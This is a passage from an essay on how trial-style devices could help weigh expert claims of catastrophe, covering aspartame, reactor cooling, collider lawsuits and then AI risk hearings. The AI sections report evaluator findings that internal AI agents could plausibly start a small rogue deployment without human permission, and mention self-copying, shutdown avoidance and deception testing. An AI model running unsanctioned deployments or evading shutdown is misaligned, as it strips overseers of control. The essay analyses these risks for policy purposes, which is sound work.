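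The board heard three days of testimony in early 1980 and gave its decision that October. It found that aspartame would not cause the kind of brain damage that Olney and Turner had first complained of. But it sided with Olney on tumours, because the rat studies did not rule them out and there was some evidence that aspartame might cause them. The board therefore withdrew approval pending more tests.

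The first question was easier because it was about dose. Phenylalanine, a component of aspartame, can harm a fetus if the mother's blood contains too much of it. A 60-kilogram adult would have had to swallow about 600 aspartame tablets, or drink 24 litres of sweetened drinks, in one sitting to reach even a cautious estimate of the harmful level. The tumour question had no such margin, because the FDA treated an additive as unsafe if it caused cancer at any dose.

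In July 1981 the FDA's new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, accepted the board's finding on brain damage, rejected its finding on tumours and approved aspartame. His advisers were divided. UPI's *NutraSweet* (1987) reports that three statisticians on his six-member review team thought Searle had not proved the sweetener safe, and that one of them, Satya Dubey, called the tumour data "worrisome". A later FDA statement, reproduced by Diabetic Gourmet, says that Hayes cited additional data from a Japanese study. Congress's auditors found no evidence that anyone had pressured him (GAO, *Food and Drug Administration*).

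Hayes and the board could disagree without either misreading the rat studies. The law required Searle to show a "reasonable certainty" that aspartame was harmless, and people who agree about the data may still disagree about how much doubt is reasonable. The FDA had also asked the board whether to allow aspartame, so even this board did not separate facts from policy the way Kantrowitz wanted.

The hearing did make public doubts about aspartame that the FDA's written review had not. The agency had approved the sweetener in 1974, but six years later three independent scientists, one of them a pathologist, said in a reasoned public decision that the evidence on tumours was too weak to support approval. Hayes then had to explain in detail why he disagreed. The hearing did not end the argument, however. In the 1990s the FDA was still answering claims that aspartame causes brain tumours, pointing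 out that brain cancers in the United States had been increasing since 1973, years before aspartame went on sale, and had levelled off after 1985.

### Questioning the reactor experts

The hearings on emergency reactor cooling were much longer and harder fought. If a large pipe breaks in a nuclear plant, the water that cools the core can escape. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat and can melt, so emergency pumps must flood the core quickly. In small-scale tests in Idaho around the end of 1970, most of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the simulated core. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued interim safety rules in June 1971 and kept licensing plants.

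Local groups were already challenging individual plants. At one licensing hearing, the objectors' lawyer brought in Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who had co-written a critique of the new rules, to help cross-examine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work, has published the transcript. The AEC held one national hearing on emergency cooling rather than argue about it separately at every plant.

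The hearing began in January 1972. According to Ford and Kendall (1974), the participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utility companies, and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as its technical arm. The board that took the evidence consisted of AEC employees. The sessions took about six months in total, spread over a year and a half, and the transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages.

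The critics had no reactor or laboratory, so they could not run rival experiments. But they could get the AEC's internal documents and question the people who wrote them. Two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, turned out to have warned in 1971 that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to justify licensing. Researchers at the AEC's own laboratories also testified that they had doubts, and Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge named others who shared them.

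The hearing's main achievement was to reveal how many of the AEC's own specialists were uneasy, which the AEC had not told the public in its written case for the rules. In the solvent case, the equivalent would be for the worker's lawyer to cross-examine the manufacturer's chemists, who know far more about the product than any expert he could hire. Kantrowitz's proposed science court might have missed these specialists, because each side would have chosen its own advocates and the AEC would have been unlikely to choose Rittenhouse.

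The AEC's final rule, announced in December 1973, lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal tubes around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. It also limited how much of the metal could oxidise and required companies to use pessimistic assumptions in their calculations, such as how much heat the fuel would still be producing. These were real changes, though much smaller than the critics wanted. Meanwhile, the plants kept running. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others asked the AEC to shut down twenty of them or reduce their operation, arguing that the interim rules were inadequate, but the AEC refused and an appeals court upheld the refusal (Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975)).

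The hearing could not settle whether emergency cooling would work in a real reactor, because nobody had tried it in one. In the late 1970s researchers in Idaho tested it by draining a small working reactor, and the fuel stayed considerably cooler than the pessimistic calculations had predicted. In 1988 the NRC began to let companies use more realistic calculations. The AEC's doubters had been right that the evidence in 1971 was poor, even though the systems later did better than they had feared.

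The hearing's eighteen months of determined cross-examination also dealt mostly with one kind of accident, the sudden break of a large pipe, and did little to prevent the different accident that happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. There, water escaped through a valve that had stuck open. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and throttled the pumps back, and about half the core melted.

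Boyer's *Alternatives to Administrative Trial-Type Hearings* describes a common complaint that trial-like hearings at federal agencies were slow, cumbersome and repetitious. Critics of these hearings wanted agencies to make more general rules instead of deciding case by case. But the reactor hearing was already an attempt to make a general rule, and it took two years because the participants insisted on questioning witnesses. That questioning was also how the AEC's critics found out what its specialists thought.

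### Suing to stop a black hole

Apart from the 2026 trials over AI, courts have come closest to judging a claim about human extinction from a technology in a series of lawsuits about the Large Hadron Collider. The collider is a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border in which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, smashes protons together. In 2001 physicists showed that such collisions might create tiny black holes if space has extra dimensions. Critics feared that one could survive, sink into the Earth and slowly swallow it.

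*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), an article by an American law professor, describes the lawsuits that sought to stop CERN's collider. A Swiss court dismissed one because treaties protect CERN from being sued there. Another, in Germany, also failed. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short email turning down a request for an emergency order, without giving reasons.

Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued without a lawyer, arguing that American agencies had helped to build the Large Hadron Collider without first studying its environmental impact, as US law requires for major federal projects. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled that the government's role was too small to make the collider a major federal project, so she had no jurisdiction. The government had contributed $531 million,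 less than 10% of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN. Gillmor acknowledged that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she thought the law the plaintiffs relied on was not meant to bring it into court.

In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the case could not go ahead, but for different reasons. The judges held that Wagner could not sue over a "speculative fear of future harm", and that a ruling against the American government would not stop CERN. The collider started up while the appeal was pending, and no court heard witnesses on whether the harm was as speculative as the judges thought. The litigation therefore revealed almost nothing about the danger.

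### How could a judge have decided?

Johnson thinks a court with jurisdiction could have stopped the collider if the evidence justified it. In a 1946 case, a railway asked a court to stop a mine from removing the coal pillars that held up a mountainside above the railway's tracks. The two sides called about the same number of experts, and the trial judge thought a landslide onto a passing train very unlikely. The appeals court still ruled for the railway, saying that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

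A judge could at least understand a landslide, but John Ellis, one of CERN's senior theorists, suggested that the main safety paper might be too hard even for physicists from other fields. A judge could not choose between the experts by looking for bias either, because around half the world's particle physicists used CERN for their research, and the experts were "either afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives". Johnson argues that the Daubert factors also break down. The critics' theory could be proved only if the world was destroyed, and testing for general acceptance would mean asking particle physicists whether their own field had judged its experiment properly.

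He proposes that the judge ask how likely the experts are to be mistaken, instead of whether they are right. The judge would consider how settled the underlying theory is, how likely the calculations and data are to contain errors, whether group pressure has discouraged doubt, and who had something to gain. Lawyers and judges are used to investigating the last two.

On the first, she would have seen CERN and its colleagues change their argument twice in ten years:

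| Year | Why colliders were supposed to be safe | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | They would not be powerful enough to make black holes | In 2001 theorists showed that the new collider might be |
| 2003 | Any black hole would evaporate at once | In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it |
| 2008 | Black holes would grow too slowly to matter, or else would already have destroyed certain dense stars | Still the main argument when Johnson wrote |

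The third argument depended partly on eight white dwarf stars, and the safety paper took its observations of five of them from a single article by astronomers. They presumably did not expect anyone to use the article to show that an experiment would not destroy the world.

For the second inquiry Johnson borrows a formula from three Oxford philosophers:

chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

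Suppose physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, but an argument like theirs has one chance in 1,000 of containing a serious mistake. If it does, suppose the real risk is one in 10,000. The second part of the formula is then one in ten million, a hundred times the physicists' figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that they have made a mistake.

This is a good reason to distrust extremely small probabilities, but it does not produce a reliable larger one. Studies of published errors give a rough idea of how often arguments are flawed, but they can't be used to estimate how dangerous the collider would be if this particular argument were flawed. The figure of one in 10,000 used above for that danger is made up. If it were one in a billion instead, a flaw in the argument would hardly matter.

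Johnson's evidence about conflicts of interest is harder to answer. All five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division. One of them had written the main safety paper with a physicist who was about to take up a visiting position at CERN. Johnson remarks that a drug company would have caused a scandal if it had assessed its own product like this. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he adds that Ellis later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion", and that CERN officials had instructions to say that the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small.

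Ellis may have meant that the answer was already obvious, since the Earth and other bodies have survived billions of years of being hit by cosmic rays, often with more energy than the collider can produce. But a lawyer could have asked him under oath what he meant, and whether anyone at CERN had privately estimated a probability. A hearing might have answered those questions, which no written review had done.

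A judge who followed Johnson would still find it hard to decide whether to halt a project. American courts may halt an activity until trial if there are "serious questions" about it and a halt would do much less harm than carrying on. When the possible harm is extinction, the second condition is always met. The decision then depends on whether there are serious questions, and nearly any experiment at the edge of knowledge could raise them, because it involves new theory, complicated calculations and experts who want it to go ahead. Johnson admits that if judges stopped whatever they couldn't understand, frivolous objectors could halt any sufficiently complicated project. A judge can use his four inquiries to assess how much to trust an assurance of safety, but not to estimate how large the danger is. Johnson himself thought a disaster was very unlikely, and he did not say whether a court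 should have stopped the collider.

The collider's years of running without incident are less reassuring than they sound, because a black hole might take 300,000 years to consume the planet, according to one calculation in the safety paper.

### Review without a courtroom

In an earlier dispute, a critic working alone and in writing found errors that no court had identified. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York, two groups of physicists wrote papers to show that it would not turn the Earth into a small ball of exotic matter. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2000), by the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, examines both. As Johnson recounts, one group had concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but its calculations showed only that a disaster was unlikely very early in such a run. The other had put the risk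 below one in 5,000 on one set of assumptions and called this a comfortable margin. After Kent pointed out the problems, the second group revised its figures, dropped its claim about acceptable risk, and thanked him.

Kent's paper has a CERN report number as well as a Cambridge one, so a connection with a laboratory evidently doesn't prevent a physicist from criticising this kind of work. But he volunteered his criticism, and nobody was required to answer it.

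In *Catastrophe* (2004), Judge Richard Posner proposed making such reviews compulsory. A federal board would examine risky research, including high-energy physics, and could forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. He also wanted lawyers to learn more science. WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005) reports that he was open to an international environmental protection agency, limits on what foreign students may study, and even torture to find terrorists. A hostile review, *Posner's Catastrophes and Ours* (2006), argued that he answered every danger with a more powerful state and overlooked the danger from the state itself.

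Posner thought the government should compare costs and benefits, an approach to safety that goes back to Learned Hand. He valued RHIC's ten years of research at $2.1 billion and put the cost of building and running the machine at $1.7 billion. He assumed a one in ten million chance of extinction each year, and a loss of about $500 trillion if it happened. Over ten years, that risk added an expected cost of $500 million, leaving RHIC with a net loss of $100 million.

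Johnson raised the guess for the value of the research to $3 billion and cut the guess for the value of a human life from Posner's $50,000 to $35,000. With his other adjustments, this reduced the loss from extinction to about $180 trillion and gave RHIC a net benefit of $1.1 billion. Economists more often value a life at about $5 million, which would put the loss at $30 quadrillion even without counting future generations and make RHIC look like a terrible idea. Posner chose the low figure because people demand very little money to accept tiny risks. Johnson replies that someone killed by an unlikely accident has lost as much as someone killed by a likely one.

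A review board could do useful work without such a calculation. Kent recommended that people agree on an acceptable level of risk well before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it join the debate. Another physicist, Francesco Calogero, suggested two teams, one to assess the danger as objectively as possible and the other to try to prove that the experiment was dangerous. That would keep the best feature of the reactor hearing, an opponent assigned to find weak points, without needing a plaintiff who can establish jurisdiction. The board would still need authority over the project. Posner's board could have stopped RHIC on Long Island, but it would have had no more power than Judge Gillmor over a collider near Geneva.

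## Which courtroom devices could help judge claims of AI catastrophe?

A trial deals with something that has already happened. The worker in the solvent case is ill, and the solvent either caused his disease or didn't. A claim that AI will or won't cause a catastrophe is a forecast, and whether it comes true depends partly on what people do after hearing it. If governments act on a warning and nothing goes wrong, nobody may find out whether the action was necessary.

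Courts can also undo some of their mistakes. An appeals court can reverse a judgment, and a company that paid damages can get its money back. A government that had restricted AI unnecessarily could lift the restriction, though it couldn't recover the cures and income lost in the meantime. If it wrongly ignored a danger of extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

The solvent manufacturer has to hand over relevant documents when the worker's lawyer asks for them. AI companies hold much of the key evidence about their systems, such as unreleased models, test results and incident records, and they mostly decide who sees it. There is also no single verdict on AI, because legislators, regulators, voters and the companies' own staff reach separate conclusions at different times, and none of them has to hear both sides first.

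### How likely must a danger be before anyone acts?

"More likely than not" is a sensible standard when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Wrongly making a manufacturer pay a worker a million dollars is about as bad as wrongly denying the worker that money. Criminal courts require more certainty. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that ratio means convicting only when guilt is at least 91% likely.

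The general rule is:

threshold for acting = cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm, and a precaution that would prevent it causes one. Skipping the precaution when the danger is real causes 99 more units of harm than taking it, and taking it when there is no danger causes one unit needlessly. The precaution is then worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. A legislator who puts the chance at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, should take the precaution even though she thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen. So an expert who testifies only that a catastrophe is unlikely has not given her a reason to do nothing.

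The 1% threshold applies only if the precaution would prevent the catastrophe. If it would prevent only one catastrophe in ten, perhaps because other countries continue development, the threshold rises to 10%. A precaution can also do harm, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead, and the calculation should include that harm.

### When experts dispute the probability

The calculation needs a probability, but experts on AI don't agree on one. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried expert put it at 20%. A 1% threshold falls between those estimates, so the legislator still has to decide whom to believe.

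She could avoid that by assuming a larger loss. If wrongly doing nothing is 999 times as bad as wrongly acting, the threshold drops to 0.1%, which is below even the sceptics' estimate. But anyone who imagines a big enough loss can justify almost any precaution against almost any danger, and a court that accepted this reasoning could end up halting every complicated physics experiment. Opponents of a restriction can do the same by imagining the billions of lives that AI might have saved.

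In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) objects to asking for a single probability. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. As many as four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you guess that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance.

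An expert's estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe can hide very different amounts of ignorance. If she has no ignorance, Belief and Plausibility are both 25%. If she has hardly any evidence, Belief might be 0.1% and Plausibility 99.7%. Lohn would have policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would tell a legislator more than the 25% alone, but not what to do when her 1% threshold falls between Belief and Plausibility.

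An essay on the blog AI Snake Oil argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Planned Obsolescence disagrees about the danger but has some sympathy with the argument, reasoning that looser standards of evidence would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than well-made AI laws. But a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide whether to regulate AI companies, and if it leaves them alone, it is in effect treating the risk as below its threshold for acting.

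It can, however, start with measures that produce evidence. Suppose a legislator puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5% and would take a precaution only if it were at least 1%. Suppose also that a law requiring companies to disclose their test results would reveal a warning sign 50% of the time if the danger were real, and 5% of the time if it weren't. A warning sign would raise her estimate to about 4.8%, enough for her to act. On the same scale as before, the law is worth about 0.2 to her, or a fifth of the cost of the precaution. The figures are invented, and the law is worth nothing if she would ignore the warning sign, but the example shows why someone who doubts the danger might still vote to gather more evidence.

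### What each device needs

Most courtroom devices could produce such evidence or help people weigh it. The table also includes two that trials lack, scored forecasts and adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree investigate their disagreement together.

| Device | What it needs | Does it exist for AI? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | A list covering pay, shares and donors, and someone to check it | Partly, in legislatures | Listeners dismiss a sound argument because of who paid for it |
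| Testing the claim | A claim precise enough to be wrong, with its data | In some outside reviews of companies' reports | Nobody has a settled test for the danger |
| Questioning by informed opponents | Documents in advance, and enough time | Rarely | Questioners make speeches or attack the person |
| Experts heard together | Opponents willing to list what they agree on | Mainly in research | The more fluent expert wins |
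| Appointed panels | A way of choosing members that both sides accept | Yes, internationally | The panel is slow and sees mostly published work |
| Blinded review | Material that doesn't reveal where it came from | Hardly at all for claims about catastrophe | Reviewers guess the company |
| Compelled access | Legal power, and a way to protect secrets | Mostly by agreement instead | The company censors the findings or withdraws |
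| Scored forecasts | Questions with answers in the next few years | Yes | Short-term skill may not carry over to rare disasters |
| Adversarial collaborations | Weeks of work in good faith | A few | Neither side moves |

### Who pays the witness?

The US House of Representatives requires witnesses from outside government to disclose some of their interests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), they must provide a curriculum vitae and list any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing and that they or an organisation they represent received in the past 36 months. They must also say whether they hold a role such as director, officer or adviser in any organisation with an interest in the subject.

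Private pay, shares and donations are not on the list. A professor who used to work for an AI company and still owns $5 million of its shares could testify against a safety law without mentioning the shares. A campaigner could testify for the law without mentioning that one donor who fears AI pays most of her organisation's costs. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the watchdog group POGO, adds that each committee has to enforce the rule itself and that ambiguity in self-reporting creates a loophole. For example, a witness can take a narrow view of which payments relate to the hearing.

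Legislatures could ask witnesses to disclose their pay, past testimony and publications in the same detail that a federal court requires of the toxicologist in the solvent case. They could also ask about shares and major donors.

Lawyers' ethics rules generally forbid paying an expert witness a fee that depends on the verdict. An executive whose shares would fall if a bill passed has much the same stake in the outcome. Legislators should still hear him, but as they would a party to a lawsuit. In Musk's suit against OpenAI, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the defence ask about Musk's own AI company because his credibility and possible financial incentives were directly at issue.

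Interests can also affect people who advise governments without testifying. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the British minister for AI, House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah asked about Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public body that funds AI research. Onwurah asked what conflict-of-interest assessment the government had made, and whether it would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by recusal from particular decisions.

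### Testing the claim instead of excluding the person

Judges use the Daubert standard to decide whether to admit expert testimony. In a public argument, where no one can rule an expert inadmissible, people can use the same questions to decide how much weight a claim deserves. These include what would show the claim to be false and how far its conclusion goes beyond the data.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did something like this in May when it reviewed the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates AI research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, which relied partly on a survey about how Anthropic's staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had found that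 people answer such questions inaccurately.

Anthropic published another risk report in August. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A reader can follow this kind of criticism without deciding whether Anthropic is honest, and it is more useful to a legislator than a simple yes or no.

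Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, welcomes outside checks on AI companies but thinks it is too soon to talk about "auditing" them. Accountants can check a company's books against agreed rules, but AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that could be checked in the same way. Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a behavioural test only because training taught it to pass. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public, so that researchers can develop standards by arguing about it instead of having to trust an evaluator's private judgment.

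### Questions on a day's notice

In a federal court, the worker's side must normally hand over the toxicologist's report at least 90 days before trial. A House committee is supposed to publish a witness's written statement at least 24 hours before the hearing "to the extent practicable", but may publish it as late as the day after the hearing. Each member normally gets five minutes to question the witness. An opposing expert would often have only one night to check the statement, find the weak study and draft good questions.

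Committees could fix much of this themselves. House rules allow a committee to let some members or staff question a witness for longer, up to an hour in total, and the minority party can insist on calling its own witnesses on at least one day. A committee could also require witnesses to submit their statements a month ahead and invite each witness's critics to supply written questions. These steps would fall well short of the reactor cooling hearings, but they would give members better questions to ask than whether a witness is an alarmist.

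A committee could also ask opposing experts for a joint statement and then have them testify together, as English and Australian courts sometimes do. This would cost very little, and experts who disagree about the risk of extinction might still agree on what current models did in a particular test.

### Panels and blinded reviewers

Governments already have expert panels on AI. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its first full edition came out in January 2025. About a hundred experts contributed under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel nominated by some thirty countries and several international bodies. The report said that some experts considered loss of human control implausible, some considered it likely, and some considered it only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. A legislator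 who heard only one expert from each extreme would not learn about the third group.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They produce a yearly report meant to inform policy without recommending any, which is close to the division of labour Kantrowitz wanted for his science court.

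Both bodies mainly summarise other people's research, and neither can make a company hand over documents. A yearly report on AI also goes out of date quickly. The choice of members is another problem. Bengio had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so a sceptic may see him as a partisan chair, much as critics saw those who wrote the climate chapter in the judges' manual as partisan. His defenders can point out that the report also gives the sceptics' view.

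The judge in the breast implant litigation gave his panel a much narrower job, and a legislature could do the same with an AI panel. It could ask, for example, whether the AI agents that companies now use internally could copy themselves to outside computers without anyone noticing. That is much easier to answer than whether AI is dangerous.

Blinded review would be harder to arrange. An intermediary could pick reviewers at random and give them a company's safety argument with the name removed, but there are so few leading companies that a specialist would often recognise the model. Removing the name also wouldn't correct for the bias of a reviewer who is already convinced that all advanced AI is dangerous, or that none of it is. Blinding would work better on smaller tasks, such as scoring records of a model's behaviour for signs of deception without knowing whether they came from a version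 the company said it had fixed.

### Getting at the evidence

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial run in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to material the public can't see. The companies provided their most capable internal models, the unedited reasoning those models write out before they answer, and information about how the companies used and monitored AI internally.

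METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

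The companies could not veto this report, but they could remove or anonymise their own non-public information. Until a company approved the use of that information, it could also leave the exercise without METR telling anyone. This resembles a lawyer's freedom to consult an expert, dislike the answer and never mention it. It also prevents the public from drawing the inference that the economists' models rely on, because people can't hold a company's silence against it if they don't know it had anything to disclose.

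METR's access at Anthropic then grew. In March METR read an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by one of the company's models and assessed whether Anthropic was justified in withholding parts from the public. A judge does something similar when she reads disputed documents in private. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

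On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to employees'. The company gave up its veto but kept the right to redact certain kinds of information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

Three weeks later, redaction still limited what readers could learn from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore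 know what important evidence is missing but can't judge whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, writing that the missing material could help other developers move faster. The company accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. White confirmed METR's finding that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of an earlier period, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking to see the report in confidence and giving the company until 11 December.

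American courts deal with this problem routinely. A judge can make a company give its trade secrets to the other side under a protective order, which lets the opposing lawyers and experts read the documents but not publish them. Byrne was asking for much the same access, but without a judge's power to compel it. A Commons committee can formally demand papers, but in practice it can do little to punish a refusal, especially by a company based abroad.

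Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant would normally have to withdraw from auditing people she had lived with or dated.

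Gyges is right about authority. The evidence on independence is mixed. METR has published several conclusions that Anthropic would probably not have chosen, but it also admits that its need for good relations with companies affected the trial run. It objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not think very relevant. In the experiment by Murrie and colleagues, a brief pitch that included a hint of future work shifted experts' scores, and METR likewise hopes for future access. Money may matter less, since METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

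A law could remove some of this pressure by giving evaluators a right of access that companies couldn't withdraw, and by having someone other than the company choose them. It would not ensure that the evaluators were competent or settle what they should measure. It would give more people access to very sensitive information, so the evaluators would need good security.

### Scoring the forecasters

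Courts hardly ever learn whether an expert was right, but forecasters can be checked if they answer questions whose outcomes will become known. A common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave a 90% chance to an event that happened scores 0.01, and someone who gave it a 10% chance scores 0.81.

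The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards honesty, which a paid expert's fee does not. A forecaster who believes the chance of an event is 20% can expect a score of 0.16 if she says so, 0.20 if she says zero to sound reassuring, and 0.25 if she says 50% to sound worried.

Some forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament can now be checked. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, reports that a 2025 follow-up found that both specialists and superforecasters had badly underestimated near-term progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that did happen. That is a reason to rely less on their very low estimate of extinction risk, though perhaps not much less, because predicting how well an AI will do in a test is a different skill from predicting whether it will kill anyone.

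Forecasts of extinction can't be scored in time to be useful. If a 20% risk by 2100 were spread evenly over 75 years, the chance of surviving any given five years would be 98.5%, so five quiet years are almost no evidence against the people who say 20%. A legislature that wants to use track records has to collect written forecasts of events that would come earlier, such as an AI agent evading its operators for a week.

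### Making opponents look for the disagreement

The 2023 study that produced the estimates of 0.12% and 20% was an attempt to find such events. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking by video. Each group had to look for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates as much as possible.

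The two groups barely converged. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants said that the project's arguments had not caused the change. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement. The study later appeared in a journal as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

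Some of the findings would still help a legislator. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental tasks by 2100, with median estimates of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They disagreed far more about speed. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct.

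One of the most useful questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Theory had not persuaded the sceptics, but they said real demonstrations would change their minds. But the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point.

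One reader of the results argued that if a case fails to persuade intelligent people with a record of accurate predictions, it probably isn't good enough. This is a fair challenge to the worried group, but it is weaker now that superforecasters have predicted AI progress so badly. The worried participants also spent a median of 31 hours on the project, compared with 80 for the sceptics. They were recruited through referrals from the project's funder and a community that takes extinction risk seriously, so for both reasons they may not have been the best advocates for their side.

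Adversarial collaborations in other sciences don't usually end in agreement either. In a survey in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scientists who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Several in the last group said the work had shown when each side's theory holds, which is often what a legislator needs to know.

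### One hearing, three witnesses

Suppose a committee hears from an executive at an AI company, a safety campaigner, and an academic who considers talk of extinction fanciful. It could ask each of them the same questions:

1. What would you or your employer gain or lose if we believed you?
2. What did you predict about AI a few years ago, and what happened?
3. What could happen in the next two years that would change your estimate, and by how much?
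4. What evidence do you have that someone else can check?

The first answer should affect how far the committee relies on a witness's unsupported word, but it is not evidence for the other side. Lohn illustrates this with a murder trial in which Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. The other 20% is the chance that her accusation is worthless as evidence, not the chance that he is innocent. Similarly, suppose the executive is certain that his company's AI is safe, and a committee member thinks he is only 30% reliable. She should treat the other 70% as ignorance, because his shares are not evidence that the AI is dangerous. Nor are the campaigner's donors evidence that it is safe.

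The executive can probably offer the most in answer to the fourth question. If he says that tests found nothing alarming, the committee can ask who designed them, which results he left out, and whether outsiders may read those results in confidence. Once members know that a particular test exists, they can reasonably become suspicious if he refuses to disclose its results.

The campaigner may own no shares, but she would struggle to keep her job if she decided that AI was harmless, so her third answer matters most. If nothing could lower her estimate, her warning adds little to what the committee could have guessed from her job title.

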